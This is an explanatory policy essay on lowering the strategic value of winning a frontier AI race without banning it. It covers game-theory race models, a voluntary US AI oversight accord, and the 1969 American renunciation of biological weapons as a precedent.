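# Lowering the strategic value of frontier AI without banning it

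## What makes frontier AI strategically valuable, and what lowering that value means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies build them, mainly in the United States and China, but both governments treat them as a source of national power. The strategic value of such a system is the military or economic power a government expects to gain from having it, or to lose if a rival has it first. A government that expects large gains or losses has reason to build fast and to resist anything that might slow it down. President Trump, for example, said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

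Devaluation is any measure that lowers the strategic value of a capability without prohibiting it. A state might promise to keep AI out of certain military decisions, protect its nuclear forces well enough that no rival could use AI to disarm it, harden its computer networks, or share access to its best models. Governments have tried comparable measures with biological and nuclear weapons, but most of the measures for frontier AI are still proposals.

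### Why governments expect power from AI

Part of the appeal is speed, since a headquarters that lets software read its sensors and propose a response can act before a slower opponent understands what is happening. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said China's armed forces have this aim in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A US congressional commission also reported that the Chinese military is seeking the American firm Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

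Claims about AI in cyber operations already concern current use. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was not a neutral source, since he was arguing that an American lead was the best defence.

Weapons research is more speculative. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists capabilities that some strategists expect from much more advanced systems: new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences that could blunt a nuclear strike, huge coordinated drone swarms, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. The list comes from a paper by the research organisation RAND and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

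Frontier AI is also valuable for economic reasons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs, then criticises, the usual argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match the most competent humans in every cognitive field. According to that argument, a state that controlled AGI could automate most labour, grow much faster, and turn its wealth and technology into military strength. Supplying AI can also give a state leverage over its customers. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described China's release of freely downloadable models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. The committee chairmen compared the models with network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying because it was affordable and it worked.

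The last expectation is that AI will speed up AI research, and most talk of a winner-takes-all race depends on it. In the sequence Amadori and colleagues describe, AI systems eventually do most of the work of designing their successors. Progress then depends on how good the best available systems are at research, and no longer on how many human experts a laboratory can hire. The state with the better systems improves them faster, so its lead grows at an accelerating rate. If this is right, a head start of a few months could become permanent. Otherwise, each state probably benefits roughly in line with the quality of its own systems, and coming second is a fairly ordinary disadvantage.

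### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an advantage sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds the requirement that the holder can sustain its position indefinitely.

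Experts disagree about whether AI could ever provide one. Amadori and colleagues sort them into three camps. Adherents of what they call the dominance doctrine think the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its opponents easily. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a large share of human work without producing any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the rest. The third camp expects humanity to lose control of such systems, so nobody would gain an advantage.

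Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this doubt by picturing AI progress as a staircase of capability levels. Dominating rivals may require a long lead, say level 30 against level 15. That is at least as plausible as what race enthusiasts seem to assume, which is that at some level a one-step lead is enough. Long leads are hard to keep because rivals can steal a model, or learn from the leader's published work and its models' outputs. AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five levels on a common security scale, and only the fifth would stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be about twice as long, at 13 to 14 months, if they could not follow so closely.

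The figures, however, describe a period in which companies sold access to their best models and human researchers did most of the research. A laboratory that kept its best systems in-house and used them to find better training methods might leave its followers with much less to copy, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that such gains could compound. Even then, Patell and Guest note, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which is difficult when the rival has nuclear weapons. The sceptics look right about leads of today's size, but nobody has good evidence either way about a lead that automated research produces in secret.

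The dispute bears directly on devaluation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if AI offers no decisive advantage, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", because the losers could still resist the winner and might catch up in time. The race would have no finishing line, just as economic growth has none. Convincing governments of this would lower the value they place on winning, even before anyone signed an agreement or dismantled anything.

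### Three ways to ease a race

A government that wants a less intense race for frontier AI can ban the capability, make pursuing it more expensive or dangerous, or make winning worth less. Only the third option is devaluation. Similarly, two drug companies chasing the same patent would slow down if the law banned the drug, if laboratory supplies tripled in price, or if the loser could count on a cheap licence, which would make winning the patent worth less.

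In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, VOA reported. The obstacle to such a ban is verifying compliance. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that its civilian and military uses are so closely integrated, and often so nearly identical, that inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets.

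The United States already tries to make frontier AI harder for rivals to develop. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, The Straits Times reported. Sabotage and missile strikes on data centres, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states to consider if a rival nears a decisive advantage, would also hinder development. Such measures make frontier AI harder to obtain but no less valuable. They may even make it seem more valuable to the rival, since a government that goes to great lengths to keep something from others evidently thinks it worth having.

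Making the pursuit of frontier AI dangerous can overlap with lowering its strategic value. A threat to bomb the winner's data centres does both, because it also reduces what a winner could expect to keep. In practice, a measure counts as lowering strategic value if a state could complete the capability unhindered and still find it less useful against others than it had hoped.

### Which value has to fall

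Devaluation concerns the value of getting AI first far more than the total value of AI. The winner's advantage, W, is the gap between what the first state to reach a capability gains and what the second gains. It ranges from 0, where there is no gap, to 1, where the winner takes all.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a capability brings the first state a gain of 100 and the second a gain of 20. A sharing agreement raises these gains to 110 and 90. The total rises from 120 to 200, while W, the gap divided by the winner's gain, falls from 0.8 to about 0.18. Both states are better off, but a government that cares mainly about staying ahead would still count the deal as a loss. That attitude is probably a bigger obstacle to sharing than any technical problem. Cyber defence also shrinks the gap, by limiting what the winner can do to the loser.

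Military value tends to be relative. Faster decisions help against a slower enemy, but if both sides speed up equally, neither gains and both have less time to think. Much of the economic value doesn't depend on being ahead, since a new medicine cures as many patients at home when the rival has it too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises Washington for focusing on the decisive advantage that AI might give China while ignoring what it could do for health care, climate science and green technology in both countries. But economic value can also be relative, as the House committee's worry about dependence shows.

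A purely military measure therefore leaves plenty of reasons to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking stock market valuations of a trillion dollars in late 2026, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), and a promise about weapons would not change that. Lowering the military value of a lead might remove the fear from the race without slowing it much.

What a lead is worth can also differ from what governments believe it is worth. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on beliefs. A disarming first strike with AI may be technically impossible, but a leader who fears that a rival is close to being able to launch one could attack to prevent it. Observers can also imagine ties between companies and governments. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who treated the abilities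 of Google DeepMind, a private company whose AlphaGo program had reached superhuman play at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

The competition in late 2026 shows how loosely beliefs about frontier AI can be connected to measurements of it. The United States had roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that tighter chip rules and new barriers to copying could stretch China's lag to nine months. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that month that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The contest for supremacy continued.

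Yet in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Both figures may be right, since a small difference in test scores can correspond to months of work, but they leave very different impressions. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that Americans still have the impression that China is "catching up" after a year of evaluations that consistently showed Chinese models behind. She attributes this impression to figures with little bearing on frontier capability, such as China's total electricity output, which is about twice America's but cannot make up for a shortage of chips. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

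If she is right, a measure could lower the actual value of a lead without affecting the race. For example, a government might quietly decide never to use AI against a rival's nuclear forces. The rival would not know about the decision, so it would keep preparing for that possibility.

### Making a reduction believable

Announcing the decision only partly solves the problem, because a government with aggressive plans would make the same announcement. A costly signal shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by sending it. A ten-year guarantee on a washing machine works this way, because a firm that knew its machines broke after three years would ruin itself on repairs if it offered one. The definition used by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts political and reputational losses as well as financial ones.

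Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for breaking a public commitment. A manager who tells the whole staff that there will be no redundancies has more to lose by breaking that promise than one who told a single colleague in private. A promise constrains a leader only as far as the audience cares about it and can respond if it is broken. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

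Patell and Guest introduce the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes it impossible or very difficult for a state to do what it promises not to do. A landowner who promises never to build in front of a neighbour's window can give the neighbour that strip of land, after which his intentions hardly matter. For AI, the equivalent might be systems that reliably refuse to help design certain weapons, whoever asks. Developers do not yet know how to build such systems, and a rival would find it hard to confirm that the state had no others without this restriction.

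### Five questions for any measure

Whether a particular measure can ease a race depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Mechanism: how does it lower the value of a lead? It may cut what the winner gains, raise what the loser keeps, or correct an inflated belief about either.
2. Signal: how does the state show that it means it? A speech costs little. Dismantling a programme costs more and leaves something to see.
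3. Check: how can a rival verify it? Counting missile silos is easier than proving that a data centre does not contain a particular model.
4. Reversal: how easily can the state undo it? A leader can withdraw a pledge in an afternoon, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.
5. Reception: how do different governments take it? Free Chinese models give American companies cheap access to capable AI, which could pass for sharing. The House Homeland Security Committee sees in them a bid for control.

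## What race models predict when winning is worth less

A government weighing one of these measures would want to know how far W has to fall before its rival behaves differently. Economists and philosophers have approached this question with game theory, which works out what each side would do if it sought the best result for itself and expected its rival to do likewise. Such models are useful for finding the assumptions that determine whether a smaller prize slows a race, but they can't forecast what Washington or Beijing will do.

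### A worked example with two states

This illustrative game uses invented numbers. Two equally capable states each choose to race or hold back. They compete for a prize worth 100 points, of which the winner gets 50(1 + W) and the loser 50(1 − W), so the winner takes everything when W is 1 and each gets 50 when W is 0. Racing can cause a catastrophe, which destroys the prize and takes 100 points from each state. The probability of catastrophe is 15 percent if both race, 8 percent if only one does, and zero if neither does. A state that races alone always wins. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

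If neither state races, each can expect 50 points. If both race, each has an 85 percent chance of an average prize of 50 and a 15 percent chance of losing 100, for an expected 27.5. W affects neither figure, because each state is equally likely to win or lose, so a big gap helps it as often as it hurts. W matters only when one state races alone, in which case that state can expect 38 + 46W and the other 38 − 46W.

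| W | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Neither races | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | −8 | 27.5 | 50 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 0.5 | 61 | 15 | 27.5 | 50 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 0.25 | 49.5 | 26.5 | 27.5 | 50 | Do what the other does |
| 0.2 | 47.2 | 28.8 | 27.5 | 50 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

If its rival holds back, a state does better by racing when 38 + 46W is more than 50, which means W is above about 0.26. If its rival races, it does better by racing too when 38 − 46W is less than 27.5, which means W is above about 0.23. Above 0.26, both states race even though both would be better off if neither did. Between 0.23 and 0.26, both racing and both holding back are stable outcomes, because neither state can do better by changing course alone. Below 0.23, holding back is best whatever the rival does.

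Halving W from 1 to 0.5 therefore doesn't change what the states do. But it cuts the gain from racing against a restrained rival from 34 points to 11, so another measure could then be enough to prevent a race. If sanctions or audience costs took 15 points from any state that raced, both states would hold back at W = 0.5 but still race at W = 1.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get a similar result from a simple ranking of outcomes. They begin with the usual case for racing, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0. Lowering the value of a mutual race to 1, to account for catastrophic risks, changes neither state's best choice. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth no more than restraint. A state that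 is sure its rival will race still does better by racing (1) than by holding back (0).

### When caution is a matter of degree

The worked game has sharp thresholds because each state has only two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) lets competitors choose how careful to be. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

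A successful winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity corresponds to W, since both measure how much worse losing is than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas show the effect of halving the gap, e, for two teams that know each other's capabilities, with a maximum capability of 2. The probability of disaster falls from about 42 percent when e is 1 to about 23 percent when e is 0.5. Both teams still race, but the leading team has less reason to cut corners.

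A less intuitive result is that knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With the same two teams and enmity (e) at 1, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It is 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows nothing sees little to gain from a small cut in safety, because it can't tell whether the cut would decide the race. A leader that can see a runner-up close behind has to cut safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. The leader's safety level then equals the capability gap divided by enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.2 instead, the leader can be completely safe.

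The result doesn't always hold. When capability counts for little and enmity is low, teams that know everything about each other can be safer than teams that know only about themselves. Complete ignorance is also unrealistic, since governments already have rough estimates of who is ahead. Still, the result suggests that openness alone may not make a race safer. An inspection that shows two states are nearly level could make both hurry, unless something has already lowered the value of winning.

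### Does fear of catastrophe restrain anyone?

In the May 2026 preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues return to a choice between two options, aiming to show that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. A front-runner and a laggard each decide whether to race, with a 15 percent risk of losing control of the resulting system, or to pause and take full precautions. A state that pauses can still win, though more slowly, and there is no catastrophe if it does.

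The outcome in these race models depends on four quantities. The capability gap is how far the front-runner is ahead. W is the winner's advantage, so a safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W. C is the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win, so at C = 2 a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Finally, σ is uncertainty about the technology.

Different combinations produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds:

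- In Safe Harmony both states prefer to pause, because they dread a catastrophe more than they want to win.
- In Preemption both race, because they fear the rival's lead more than the catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In Trust both would pause if each were confident that the other would.
- In Subversion the front-runner pauses because it can win safely, while the laggard races because a reckless sprint is its only real chance.

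A smaller W enlarges the area in which a mutual pause is stable. Roussel and colleagues map this area for W = 1 and W = 0.7, with σ at 0.1 in both. By their formulas, a mutual pause between two equally capable states is stable at W = 1 once C exceeds about 1.6, and is the only stable outcome once C exceeds about 8.9. At W = 0.7, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Cutting W by less than a third therefore roughly halves the fear that leaders need before a pause can hold, though they would still need a lot of trust in each other.

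When one state is ahead, lowering the value of winning, W, mainly affects the laggard. Suppose the front-runner leads by 0.2 and both put C at 2.5. At W = 1 the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, but at W = 0.7 both pause. If the model is anywhere near right, an American measure that reassures only Americans fails to reassure the laggard, whose decision is most in doubt.

Doubling the uncertainty σ to 0.2 at W = 1 lowers the upper figure for equal states from 8.9 to about 2.2, a larger drop than the cut in W produces. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas it measures how little a head start or a burst of speed determines the outcome. That is close to the disagreement about whether a short lead would be enough to dominate.

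Roussel and colleagues also argue that C is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. If so, states might drift towards restraint even if no one lowers the value of winning. Tan (2026) disagrees in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. His model covers the end of a race, when either side could deploy a powerful system and each must decide whether to go first. In the model, a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, whoever caused it. The harm therefore reduces the payoff from going first and the payoff from waiting by the same amount, so its size doesn't affect the decision. As a result, states deploy in some cases even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range of cases the "suicide region", and it grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

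The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses lowers the overall chance of catastrophe. In Tan's, waiting only means that the rival takes the same risk instead. In the worked game, if one racing state is as dangerous as two, so that the 8 percent becomes 15, then racing is the best reply to a racer at any W above zero, however much worse a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues' assumption seems more plausible for the years before anyone is close to success, and Tan's for the last few months.

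In Tan's endgame, if the second state is guaranteed a share S of the prize, the gap W is 1 − 2S, which falls to zero with an equal split. Tan calculates how large S must be for a state to wait as long as a planner who counted the harm to both sides. W must fall to I / (I + 2(1 − π)D), where I is the cost of deploying the system, π the probability that it is safe, and D the cost of a disaster. The two sides would therefore have to share more equally if the possible disaster were worse. With I = 10 and π = 0.85, W must fall to 0.25 when D = 100 and to about 0.03 when D = 1,000.

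### Racing laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models a race among three AI laboratories rather than states. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Faster research shortens the period but leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. If they avoid one, a single laboratory wins the prize of commercial leadership, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

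Racing laboratories put half their computing power into this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule, chosen to maximise their joint profit, would cut the research to almost nothing, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to about 6 percent.

Gan attributes the difference to the contest for the prize and to each laboratory counting only a third of the danger its own speed creates, since its two rivals bear the rest. To measure the effect of the contest, Gan changes the model so that a laboratory still wins the prize but arriving early no longer improves its chances. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent and closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule.

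The order of removal makes a big difference, however. If each laboratory first has to count all the danger from its own research, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The two forces multiply each other, so removing either one first closes most of the gap. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap when done first and 20 percent when done second, for an average of 44.

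A partial cut in the prize also helps in this model. In Gan's main case, the winner gets four times as much as each of the others. Dividing the gap by the winner's gain gives a W of 0.75. If the winner gets only twice as much, W is 0.5, the share of computing power spent on research falls from 50 to about 8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Like the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, the laboratories can slow down by small amounts, so even a small cut in the prize has some effect.

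The 18 months and the 75 percent describe a scenario, not the actual industry, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research, and set the strength of the contest so that the model would produce that share. The contest's large role is therefore partly built into the model. States also differ from laboratories. A company that loses the race loses business, while a government may fear for its independence, and no higher authority can impose a common rule on governments. Gan covers agreements between countries in a separate paper.

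### A measure that leaves the prize alone

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord sets out four layers of oversight for each company, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with biological threats. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor also checks it, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

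The Accord names no common auditor or testing method and sets no penalties. It is one page long, and the president called the approach "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that officials from the administration's AI task force later met the companies and set a deadline for the external auditor.

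The audits don't change what a company gains by winning the race, so the laboratories in Gan's model race as hard as before. If the audits led every laboratory to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, but the laboratories would put all their remaining computing power into research. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 percent. They would also slow to the pace of a common rule if they all published their findings at once.

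A drop from 75 to 54 percent would still be valuable. But making racing safer can also encourage it, as the worked game shows. Suppose better safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe from 15 to 10 percent when both states race, and from 8 to 5 percent when one does. Racing then becomes the best choice when W exceeds about 0.16, down from 0.26. At W = 0.2, two states that would have held back now race, and each state's expected payoff falls from 50 points to 35. A safety measure is less likely to backfire in this way if W is lowered at the same time.

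### Who measures W?

In all these models, the modeller chooses the value of the prize rather than estimating it from what governments or companies have done. *Racing to the Precipice* compares enmity of 1 with enmity of 0.5, Roussel and colleagues compare W = 1 with W = 0.7, and Gan makes an assumption about how much of the industry's value depends on winning.

Gan's mathematics suggests why that would be hard. From the speed at which laboratories race, an observer can work out only the size of the prize multiplied by how much a head start helps to win it. A huge prize that depends only slightly on arriving first would produce the same speed as a modest one that nearly always goes to the leader. An intelligence agency watching a rival's data centres fill up would probably have the same difficulty, because it would see how hard the rival was trying but not what the rival hoped to gain.

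The thresholds also depend on how W is scaled. In the worked game, W is the gap divided by the whole prize. Dividing by the winner's part alone, as Roussel and colleagues in effect do, would move the two thresholds from 0.26 and 0.23 to about 0.41 and 0.37. No government should treat such figures as targets. A smaller gap never makes the race worse in any of the models, but a moderate cut has a visible effect in only some of them.

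Leaders act on what they believe W to be. Suppose the true value in the worked game is 0.2 but both governments think it is 0.5. Both race and expect 27.5 points each, although restraint would have given them 50 and they had no real conflict of interest. A state that makes the opposite mistake and believes W is low may hold back while its rival races, and if the winner really does take all, it can expect to lose 8 points. Governments would therefore have good reason to distrust low estimates of W, especially from a rival.

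Some of the prize may be impossible to share, because only one state can have the prestige of being first, whatever happens to the military and economic gains. In the worked game, a bonus of 10 points for national prestige lowers the thresholds from 0.26 and 0.23 to about 0.17 and 0.14. With a bonus of about 29, states race even when W is zero. Crowell & Moring reported that the job of Trump's task force is to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The wording doesn't show whether he wants the lead for its own sake or for what it would bring, which affects how much devaluation could accomplish.

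Other states may race because they fear losing. In the worked game, a government that looks only at its worst possible outcome will hold back only when W is below 0.23, because above that level being left behind is worse than a mutual race. Protecting the loser would reassure such a government more than taxing the winner, but the loser would have to keep a lot. If the winner still gets 100 points, the loser must keep about 72 before restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does.

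*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that players who are losing take more risks. In each round of its game, two players choose between a safe and an unsafe move. The unsafe move saves a small cost and takes a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, towards a final prize of 100. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe move, much like the laggard in the Subversion world. The comparison is only suggestive, because a cabinet has more to lose than a player in an experiment.

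Tan describes another fear that a smaller prize would not remove. A state may believe that its own system would be safer than its rival's, and so feel obliged to win the race for everyone's sake. He finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. The extra motive to race equals the harm from a disaster multiplied by the believed difference in safety. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100 points, and a state thinks its system has a 90 percent chance of being safe against 80 percent for its rival's, the extra motive is worth 10 points. Sharing the prize does not reduce this motive, and greater alarm about AI strengthens it.

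Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing can also be self-fulfilling, because a state that races gives its opponent reason to think it must race too. At W = 0.25 in the worked game, each state prefers to hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. Two governments could therefore agree about the value of the prize and still race, because neither had given the other reason to be that confident.

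## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use living germs such as anthrax bacteria to kill or disable people, animals or crops. No treaty required him to do so, because the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of such weapons in war but not their manufacture, and the United States had not ratified it. Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear missiles. The decision is the clearest precedent for a state openly lowering its estimate of a weapon's value before any agreement banned it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) drew lessons from the decision for dealing with newer biological threats.

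### Why Washington gave the weapons up

In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, asked for the review that led to the decision, partly because he expected growing criticism of American chemical and biological programmes, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. The Vietnam War, in which American forces used tear gas and herbicides, had drawn attention to these programmes. No administration had examined the policy for more than 15 years.

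The study took about six months and involved the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and the president's scientific advisers. In October Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed his colleagues' advice to renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy all existing stocks. Laird wanted to keep only research, for defence and to guard against technological surprise. The National Security Council discussed mainly chemical weapons at its meeting on 18 November, according to a summary of the minutes in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Few members apparently thought biological weapons were worth arguing over.

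Part of the case against biological weapons was that commanders couldn't control them. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Nixon warned of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and of global epidemics. Unlike a shell, which kills where it lands, a biological agent takes days to work, depends on the wind to spread, and may infect the troops who released it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, gave Kissinger studies with similar conclusions.

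Nuclear weapons also made biological weapons largely redundant. A government considering a plague attack on American cities already had to fear nuclear retaliation, so an American plague weapon would add little deterrence. Under Nixon's secret order, available as the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States kept a chemical capability for retaliation but no biological one.

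Another likely worry was that American interest in germ weapons would make them more attractive to other countries. Germs are far cheaper than nuclear warheads, so a poor country could use them as a "poor man's atomic bomb" against a superpower. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, finds it plausible that Nixon wanted to persuade such countries that germ weapons were not worth the effort. It also calls that message misleading, because secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. The low official estimate of their military value may still have been sincere, since a weapon that kills millions can be useless to a commander who can't aim it, but anyone who knew about the trials had grounds to disagree.

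The decision also helped Nixon politically. He had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, the previous president, could not have achieved it. A renunciation that is popular at home is weaker evidence of a leader's intentions because it requires little sacrifice from him.

### From words to converted laboratories

DuBridge knew that a speech alone would not convince the world. Before the announcement he warned Kissinger of a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy. A month after it, he asked for good publicity for the destruction of the stocks, so that the world would keep believing in the new policy.

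Nixon's November statement did not mention toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Because toxins can't reproduce, officials could class them as chemicals. The United States held 23,000 cartridges of lethal botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of another toxin meant to incapacitate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making more. But the country could then produce toxins only by growing microbes, so keeping that option would have required equipment much like that of a germ-weapons plant. Foreign observers would have struggled to reconcile such equipment with the November promise. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxin weapons as well, however they were produced.

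In July 1970 Laird planned to halve the biological research budget, from about $20 million a year to $10 million. He also planned to hand the army's laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and its production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas to the federal health department. The United States destroyed its stocks, including 220 pounds of anthrax, in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the memoir of the former Soviet weapons scientist Ken Alibek, reports that about 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs.

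| Step | Kind | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of November 1969 | Words | A new statement |
| Renunciation of toxins, February 1970 | Words | A new statement |
| Cut in the research budget | Costly signal | One budget |
| Destruction of stocks | Costly signal | A working plant and some time |
| Loss of 2,200 specialist jobs | Costly signal, harder to undo with each year | Rehiring, then training as skills fade |
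| Conversion of Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff | Hard to undo | Rebuilding, which outsiders might notice |

Destroying the stocks was the most dramatic step, but converting the Pine Bluff plant was more binding, because a state that keeps its factories can grow new agents to replace those it destroys. Leitenberg estimates that the Soviet Union's reserve plants could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. Even the conversion did not guarantee that the United States would stay disarmed, since a country that rich could have built another plant.

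The renunciation was also incomplete. Nixon's secret order permitted research into "offensive aspects" of germ warfare where defence required it, but his public statement left out this exception. Some such research is hard to avoid, since designing a vaccine or a detector requires knowledge of the agent it targets. To outsiders, however, it can look like weapons work. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept toxins and 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of the president's orders.

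### A treaty and a secret expansion

In 1969 Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971, and the two superpowers then negotiated the final text. They dropped two parts of the British draft, a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection. The United States probably had less reason to insist on inspection because it had already given the weapons up and saw little value in them. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons.

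At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's offensive programme. The work eventually involved 40 to 50 facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a new organisation called Biopreparat. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describes Biopreparat as an ostensibly civilian body that managed a top-secret project to engineer new strains of disease. Leitenberg told Congress that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them.

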